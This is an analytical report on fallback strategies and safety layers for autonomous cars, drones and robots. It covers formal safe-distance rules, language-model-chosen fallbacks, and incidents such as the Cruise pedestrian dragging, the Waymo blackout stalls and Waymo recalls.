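Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built a safety layer for a real car. Their learned planner imitated 300 hours of human driving. Before the car followed a planned path, a set of hand-written rules checked three things:

1. Could the car physically drive the path, given limits on acceleration, curvature and steering?
2. Would it break a traffic rule, for instance by running a red light or leaving the drivable surface?
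3. Would it hit another road user's predicted position, or come too close?

The car followed the planner's path if it passed the checks. Otherwise, the layer generated simple alternatives along the lane, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applied the same checks to these and chose the acceptable one closest to the planner's path.

The table shows how often various events occurred per 1,000 miles in simulation.

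| Event | Learned planner alone | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions, which here include passing within 5 cm of an obstacle, fell by 95%, but there was still one about every 217 miles. The planner had often failed to allow for the size of large vehicles such as buses, a mistake that a geometric check catches easily. The safety layer also made the car drive more timidly. Vitelli and colleagues also drove the car for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board, and the safety layer was in control for about 7.9% of the time.

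The rules rely on the same detected objects and predicted movements as the rest of the system. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the lane line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, which the system had not predicted. The simulation could not properly test missed objects, because it was built from recordings of what the perception system had detected. A cyclist the system missed would also be missing from the simulation, so the car could drive through that spot without a recorded collision. The 95% reduction is therefore evidence only about planning mistakes.

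### A formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns some of these rules into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to guarantee that an automated car never causes a crash. The guarantee does not cover crashes that others cause, because no car can avoid them all. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the vehicles around it all swerve into it.

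For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes at B and the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time, then brakes at no less than b.

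Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 m before it brakes and another 120.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the safe distance is about 79 m. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at b or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. With several cars nearby, the system calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

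*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm this result for movement along the lane. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more a set of computer-checkable conditions than a method of driving. It can therefore supervise a learned planner regardless of how the planner works.

The guarantee depends on the chosen limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs about 90 m, so a car following at 79 m could hit it. A designer could avoid this by assuming the front car may stop instantly, but that would raise the distance to 135 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and want regulators to set reasonable values. The formula also depends on the car's own braking ability, which ice can reduce without any visible sign.

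The proof applies to planning and assumes the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the perception system misses the front car, the formula has no value for v_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this separately by requiring that at least two independent subsystems can detect every object.

### Fallbacks chosen by a language model

A distance rule can't tell a safe landing place from a dangerous one of the same shape. A delivery drone might have a clear path to a flat roof that is on fire. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used language models to recognise such dangers. Their method, AESOP, has a fast stage and a slow stage:

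1. Before the flight, a small language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings.
2. During the flight, the system describes what the camera sees and compares the embedding of that description with the stored ones. If none is similar enough, it raises an alarm. This takes about 0.05 seconds.
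3. After an alarm, a large language model reads the description and decides whether to continue or to go to one of several recovery sites, such as another landing pad.
4. While it waits for the answer, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every recovery site that was available at the time of the alarm. This usually makes it slow down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the language model chose. A planner that kept fallback plans but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that started planning only after it detected danger succeeded in 15%. This is good evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't test the language model's judgement, because a run counted as a success even if the site was a bad choice. In a separate test with written scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless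 ones.

The slow stage also makes false alarms less disruptive. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm on a real drone, the language model let the landing continue. But the alarm threshold used in the text-based tests flags 5% of ordinary scenes. At ten checks a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is less time than the 3.1 seconds GPT-3.5 Turbo took to answer or the 18.9 seconds GPT-4 took.

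The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 m/s, so it would cover less than 8 m in 3.1 seconds. A car at 100 km/h would cover 86 m in that time. Faster models have appeared since, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which responds in about a tenth of a second.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a method that does the slow computation before an alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing sites in the camera image, which takes about six seconds. Another model lists dangers that might occur in such a place, such as high temperature or people nearby, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the system needs only 0.011 seconds to check whether a location resembles one of the listed dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a path that avoids them.

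In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing a drone on a roof more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had something unsafe on it. AESOP's planner, adapted for the comparison, sometimes led the drone to a roof with people on it, because it did not check its destination for such dangers. A third method avoided every object, harmless or not, and often found no path.

The evidence that FORTRESS recognises danger better than a large model is weaker. On recordings from a legged robot in a room under construction, its best version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90%, compared with 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini when asked directly. With two other embedding models, FORTRESS reached 73% and 66%, and the best embedding model differed between boats, cars and the robot. FORTRESS's speed is a clearer advantage, since o3-mini took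 over three seconds to answer.

FORTRESS depends on object detectors, which are less accurate at a distance, so in simulation the drone checked the site again as it approached. In the laboratory, the real drone got its position from a motion-capture system. The method also assumes that the place of safety stays still. A car may have to merge into a lane of moving traffic to reach the hard shoulder, but Ganai and colleagues leave this to future work.

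*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) gives the language model less freedom. When an alarm sounds on a boat, the system finds the open water in a single camera image and generates short, straight paths across it. It discards the paths that fail its clearance check and numbers the rest. A vision-language model then picks a number, with 0 meaning that the boat should hold its position. The model can still choose badly among these options, but a human operator can always override it.

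### A robot may have to learn how to stop

Stopping can be a skill in itself. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models retrained not to perform a particular task. Some never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over from the original model halfway through. Others left a forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

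To fix this, they replaced every arm movement in the demonstrations of the forbidden task with a command to stay still, and every gripper movement with a command to keep the gripper open or closed as it was. They trained the model on these and on unaltered demonstrations of permitted tasks. When it took over partway through the forbidden task, it completed the task in 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and never dropped anything. In two of the three groups of tasks, it also performed permitted tasks almost as well as before.

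Liu and colleagues used only tasks for which a scripted command to hold still had already proved safe. On those tasks, a Simplex monitor that switched to the script would presumably have worked too, without any retraining. Neither approach would suit a situation where staying still is dangerous, such as when a robot is holding something over a flame.

### Fallback, manoeuvre and condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" to mean the response when an automated driving system fails or leaves its operational design domain (ODD). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them, while at Level 4 the system must perform the fallback itself. When the trip should not continue, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called the minimal-risk condition.

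The standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) defines a minimal-risk manoeuvre as the automated driving that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights.

ISO 23793-1 classifies minimal-risk manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for two of them: the straight stop, which needs only braking, and the in-lane stop, in which the car must also steer along its lane. The standard does not cover how a system detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre, so it does not help with false and missed alarms. ISO explains that many different events can make a manoeuvre necessary and that the industry has not agreed how to classify them.

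### Braking from 30 m/s

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre, though it can start sooner after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s². This is about half the deceleration that good tyres can achieve on dry tarmac, and it gives the drivers behind more time to react.

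For a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the braking time and distance are

t = v/a = 30/4 = 7.5 s

d = v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 m

If the car keeps its speed during the 10 seconds of waiting, it travels another 300 m before it starts to slow down. The system that requested the handover then has to drive for a total of 17.5 seconds and more than 400 m between the request and the standstill.

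The fallback also has to steer. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, which is gentle for a motorway, a car that brakes in a straight line stops 6.3 m from the centre of its lane. If it has 85 cm to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after about 1.5 seconds, still travelling at about 86 km/h. On a curved road, stopping in a straight line is therefore suitable only as a last resort.

The car also needs an up-to-date view of the road. In 7.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than 10 m, enough to cross almost three lanes. If a queue of traffic is 80 m ahead, braking at 4 m/s² may not be enough, and the system has to detect the queue to determine that it must brake harder.

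The vehicle keeps travelling at full speed during any delay before braking. At 30 m/s, the change detector that took 1.2 seconds to respond would add 36 m to the stopping distance, and the 1.28 seconds that FORTRESS takes to plan would add another 38 m. Together they would lengthen the 112.5 m stop by about two-thirds.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or further on

A car whose steering and perception still work can choose where to stop. The figures below assume a starting speed of 30 m/s, five seconds at that speed to move onto the shoulder before braking, and a distance of 2 km to the nearest exit.

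| Choice | Time and distance | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 7.5 s, 112.5 m | Brakes, steering and the view ahead |
| Stop on the shoulder | 12.5 s, 262.5 m | The view to the side and behind too |
| Drive to the exit at 20 m/s | About 100 s, 2 km | Almost the whole driving system |

Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged system, but leaves the car where other drivers do not expect a stationary vehicle. The shoulder is usually a safer place to stop, but to reach it the car has to cross the path of other traffic and make sure that nobody is standing there. The exit may be the safest place, but getting there means relying on a doubtful system for more than a minute and a half, during which the fault may get worse.

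The choice depends on how the risk of driving on compares with the risk of standing still. Suppose a car stopped in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash before help arrives, and stopping on the shoulder or at the exit carries no risk. Reaching the exit takes 92.5 seconds longer than stopping in the lane, so it is the better choice only if the impaired car's risk of a serious crash while driving is below about 1 in 92,500 per second. Reaching the shoulder takes only five seconds longer, so it is better than stopping in the lane if that risk is below 1 in 5,000 per second.

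Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the type of fault gives some indication. A car with one dirty camera and good lidar can probably drive slowly to the exit. A car that has lost its view to the side should not cross a lane. If the fault is in how the controller interprets the scene, its risk estimate is unreliable too. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over, because it had misclassified the collision.

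### The UN's global rules

The UN forum's June 2026 rules for fully driverless systems take two legal forms. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN regulation was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption. But the global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley explains. On 15 October 2026, officials and industry held a first workshop on how to apply the rules.

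According to UN News, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, then monitor how the vehicles perform in use.

The negotiators also changed the vocabulary. A May 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), amended two rows of an annex table to refer to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and to a deceleration of 4 m/s². An earlier version of the proposal shows that the "mitigated risk" phrase replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre". "Mitigated" is weaker than "minimal", because a stop can reduce the risk without making it as low as possible.

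The new term leaves open what counts as a good place to stop. In an April 2026 comment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out a gap in the draft's reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe location (a term the draft did not define) or came into conflict with other traffic in the process. A fleet could therefore report no failed fallbacks even if its cars regularly stopped in dangerous places.

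### When the fallback shares the fault

Suppose the perception system fails to detect a pale lorry parked across the road. The learned planner steers towards it. A rule check like SafetyNet's finds no collision, because the lorry is not on its list of objects, and the RSS formula has no vehicle to apply to. If some other fault happens to trigger a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car brakes gently while still heading for the undetected lorry. All three safeguards can fail together even when each works as designed, because they all rely on the same perception system.

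Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on independent subsystems to reduce the testing they need. They aim for fewer than one fatality per billion hours of driving, which they consider impractical to verify by driving because it would take about 30 billion miles. Suppose each of two subsystems misses a dangerous object once in about 32,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each subsystem separately on a feasible amount of data.

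The result changes greatly if the failures are even slightly related. If one in every 1,000 of the first subsystem's failures also disables the second, both fail about once in 31 million hours, more than 30 times the target rate. Fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both miss a vehicle that does not appear in those recordings. A second computer running the same software protects against a broken chip in the first, but not against the software misjudging an unfamiliar lorry.

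Some fallbacks reduce this dependence because they do not need to recognise objects. FORTRESS uses depth sensors to avoid collisions, so it can steer around a solid object without identifying it. The boat treats everything that is not water as an obstacle, although it still has to recognise water correctly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a fallback in which the machine returns to the most recent path it calculated to be safe. A car could follow such a path for a few seconds by measuring only its own movement, even if all its cameras failed. But the path does not account for anything that moved after the car calculated it, and it does not help if the perception system had already missed the lorry.

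Independent subsystems also cause more false alarms. If either of two subsystems can stop the car, and each does so wrongly once every 1,000 hours, the car makes an unnecessary stop about every 500 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would make about 60 unnecessary stops a day.

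## When does stopping or pulling over cause harm?

A car that pulls over can injure someone it has failed to detect, and a car that stays stopped can block an ambulance. Both have happened in San Francisco, and public filings describe each case. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over to reduce risk. In 2025, Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for advice from people who were getting more requests than they could answer.

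### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian walked onto a crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were approaching her side by side. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise commissioned Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct what happened, and filed the analysis with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). Parts of the public version are blacked out.

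| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
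| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed fault triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) is more critical of the driving before the impact. While she was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its planner considered only whether either would enter the car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

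### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between responses that included an emergency stop and an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The choice depended partly on which side of the car the software believed had been struck. Several errors led it to pull over:

1. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software began to lose track of the pedestrian. Just before the car hit her, it detected only that something occupied the space ahead.
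2. The lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the crash as a side impact, which called for the milder response.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, and the software rejected the position.
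4. A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, and the car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent found that the location errors contributed to the pullover but the classification errors did not, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Recognising her as a pedestrian would therefore not have been enough to prevent the pullover.

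The car also stopped without detecting that she was there. Her body resisted its movement, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classified this as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The fallback shared a fault with normal driving, because the choice of manoeuvre depended on the same tracking that had just failed.

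### Should it have waited?

A fixed rule for reaching a minimal-risk condition, or stable stop, depends on the car correctly identifying its situation. Koopman argues that such a rule is inadequate in complex situations, and a collision is one of the hardest. People may be lying where the car's body blocks its sensors, and predictions that work in ordinary traffic may no longer apply. He proposes that after a crash, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, and that it should also wait briefly for a remote assistant.

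A short wait might have been enough. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes of later interviews, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars out of traffic quickly because it had been criticised for earlier cases where they were stranded, including a line of cars that blocked streets in the North Beach district that August.

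Waiting is also risky because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, the risk of waiting in the lane for ten seconds seems small compared with driving over someone. On a motorway at night, waiting could be the more dangerous choice, which is another argument against one fixed response.

On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, quotes Cruise as saying that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary". Before the recall, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. A law firm's review found that Cruise employees had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging. The review also found that poor internet connections probably kept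 some officials from seeing it.

Other companies still let their cars pull over without asking a human. In the answers that Aurora (2026) and other operators gave Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance, Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" a human's confirmation, so a lost connection won't leave the car in traffic. But if the car has hit someone, pulling over is safe only if the car can tell where that person is.

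### Waiting at dark traffic lights

Koopman's proposal also works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited for the reply.

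This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that at about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at the junctions. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if each stop had happened during a different crossing at a dark signal, the cars would have stopped in fewer than one in four crossings, so they could usually handle a dark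 signal.

The stops that did occur had serious effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

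The agency says its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension prevents new trips but doesn't move cars already waiting at junctions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie saying he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately.

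### How shared help runs out

Waymo keeps the rate of its cars' requests confidential, so the numbers here are an illustration. The average number of assistants busy at once is the number of cars, times the requests each makes per hour, times the length of each request in hours. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, that is

1,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 ≈ 8 people

At ten requests an hour, it is about 83.

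Suppose the operator has 20 people on duty, who together can answer 40 requests a minute. This is enough on an ordinary day, when the cars need help at unrelated times and send about 17 requests in an average minute, rarely more than 30. When the lights go out, each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The moving cars then send up to 167 requests a minute, and the queue grows until so many cars are stopped that the rest send only 40. At that point 240 cars are moving and 760 are stopped. Each stop lasts about 19 minutes, including the 30 seconds a person takes to answer the request.

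Nearly half the fleet would be stationary after six minutes, so an operator that took an hour to react would be far too late. Either doubling the staff or halving the rate of requests would raise the number of moving cars to 480.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the 829 cars in the blackout area had each asked for help ten times an hour, at 30 seconds a request, they would have kept 69 assistants busy. The real figures may have been quite different. Some requests take less time, and assistants can answer only the types of request they have trained for.

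A power cut can raise both the number of requests for remote help and the share that a person has to answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant replies. An ordinary obstacle may clear while the car waits, but a traffic light without power stays dark, and the cars that sent requests about one waited for a reply.

### What Waymo changed, and what critics said

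Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would request confirmation less often and cross more decisively. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

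Fewer requests should shorten the queue. But each check Waymo removes was a chance for a person to catch a mistake, so the change is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that they do, though assistants had confirmed some of them.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right about the backlog, but the cars were designed to wait at a junction for an answer. They could have been designed to look for somewhere to park after 30 seconds.

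In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that requests for assistance were poorly sorted and assigned, which could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. If five cars are waiting in a single lane, answering the fourth car's request won't get it moving until the first has moved. If the software treats each car as independent, assistants could spend much of their time on cars that are blocked.

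Smith also raised the possibility that a power cut could disable the mobile network. The operators' letters describe fallbacks for this. Waymo's cars can drive on to find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance, and Aurora's driverless lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds. In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants were still answering, but slowly. A fallback that starts when the connection fails does not help a car that is still connected but has hundreds of requests ahead of its own.

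### Wuhan and the November floods

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). EVMagz reported that customer service staff blamed network problems, but Baidu had not given an official cause at the time.

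Some of the cars stopped on elevated highways. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries. The journalist Zeyi Yang, quoted by ForkLog, wrote that the stopped cars had caused crashes on highways and that some passengers were inside for more than an hour. One of them needed 30 minutes to reach customer support.

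Waymo cars also stopped in traffic in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded several streets. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local reports. One car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water. A passenger elsewhere said that her car had stopped in traffic and that three specialists took half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. Waymo then suspended its service for the rest of the day.

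Stopping short of floodwater is usually correct, because a car that drove in could trap its passengers. But these cars stopped in the wrong places and stayed too long. The episode also shows the limits of fixing one cause at a time. A car with data on which districts have lost power can cross a dark junction without help, but that data is no use at a flooded one.

The same report repeats a claim by the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the 2025 power cut stalled 1,600 Waymo vehicles. That figure appears to be the number of stops, 1,593, rounded up. No more than 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

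### What makes a stop safe

For a single car, where it stops matters most. Smith has argued for four years that the SAE standard on driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal-risk condition. He suggests that a system that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4. His proposal would make it harder for a manufacturer to count every stationary car as a successful fallback. It would not have prevented the Cruise dragging, because that car was trying to reach a better position. The route to a stopping place must also be safe, and sometimes it is safest for the car to stay where it is.

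A car stopped in a poor position can do more harm the longer it stays. A ten-second pause at a junction is a nuisance, but a car that is still there when an ambulance arrives can put a patient at risk. Much of the delay can come after the decision to stop, while people at the scene try to get the car moved. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and may finally have to move the car themselves, all of which takes them away from the emergency.

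Short stops can block a district if many cars make them at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops in traffic for two minutes a day. If the stops are spread evenly over 24 hours, an average of between one and two cars are stationary at any moment. If a single cause stops all the cars at once, the total stopped time is the same, but all 1,000 block the streets for the same two minutes. Cars that run the same frozen software are likely to hesitate in the same situations, so testing one car at one dark junction can't show how the whole fleet will affect the city.

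For this reason, Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports, Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants regulators to require backup remote operations. Koopman called the power cut "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for exercises to test them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, already monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available when they are overloaded.

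A regulator could quantify this. If all 1,000 cars in the illustration stopped at once, 20 assistants would need 25 minutes to answer each car once. To free every car within five minutes, the operator would need 100 assistants or a fleet of no more than 200 cars, unless the cars could clear the road without help.

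## What happens when a robotaxi drives on where it should have stopped?

A robotaxi that drives on at the wrong moment can endanger road workers, schoolchildren or its own passengers. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 over cars that did this at school buses, floodwater, freeway roadworks, closed lanes and junctions where an officer was directing traffic. The cars drove on for different reasons. At a flooded road, one car detected the danger and slowed but did not stop. On freeways, cars drove into closed lanes, and more did so after a software repair.

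A recall of this kind is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. The cars don't have to go back to a garage. Waymo owns them all, so it can change their software or restrict where they drive.

| Filed | Cars | Situation | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | School bus with its lights flashing | Stopped or slowed, then set off too early | New software |
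| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Drove in at speed | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | Entered and kept driving | No freeway driving, until a final remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Officer directing traffic by hand | Did not reliably stay stopped | New software |

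### School buses

The cars in the December 2025 recall reacted correctly to a school bus at first, but then set off too early. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed this to software features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car on.

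Those features existed before the fault, which appeared only when the August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Suppose the software moves the car when it estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is in the way. If the estimate beside a stopped school bus was 30% in the old release and is 60% in the new one, the same rule that kept the car stopped now moves it. An engineer who tested the rule and the prediction method separately might find no fault in either. The repaired software gives staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of the way.

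Waymo pointed out in the filing that there had been no collisions, and that the sensors and software for avoiding people still worked while the cars passed the buses. This argument has some force at very low speeds. In the first known case, the car had slowed to 5 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed stops in about 36 cm once the brakes act. But from 25 mph it needs about 9 m, and the bus may hide a child from the sensors until the last moment.

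Waymo's update may not have stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that cited 19 such cases in Austin. Most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars in November 2026 to find out whether the update had failed. The update may have left part of the fault in place, or the cars may also pass buses for other reasons.

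### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at a lower speed. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, but the car responded wrongly to a hazard it had already detected, so a better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

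Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a large puddle because it reduces the risk of skidding, but it doesn't remove the danger of deep water. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1%. A planner that stopped only when deep water was more likely than not would drive into many floods it had correctly identified as possible.

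The car would not need to recognise the water from very far away, because braking at 4 m/s² from 40 mph takes about 40 m. But a car that stops at a 1% chance of deep water will also stop at many puddles, and a stationary car can block traffic, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

### Freeway construction zones

The construction-zone recall of June 2026 describes 13 entries into construction zones, 12 of them on two days. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked such closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction.

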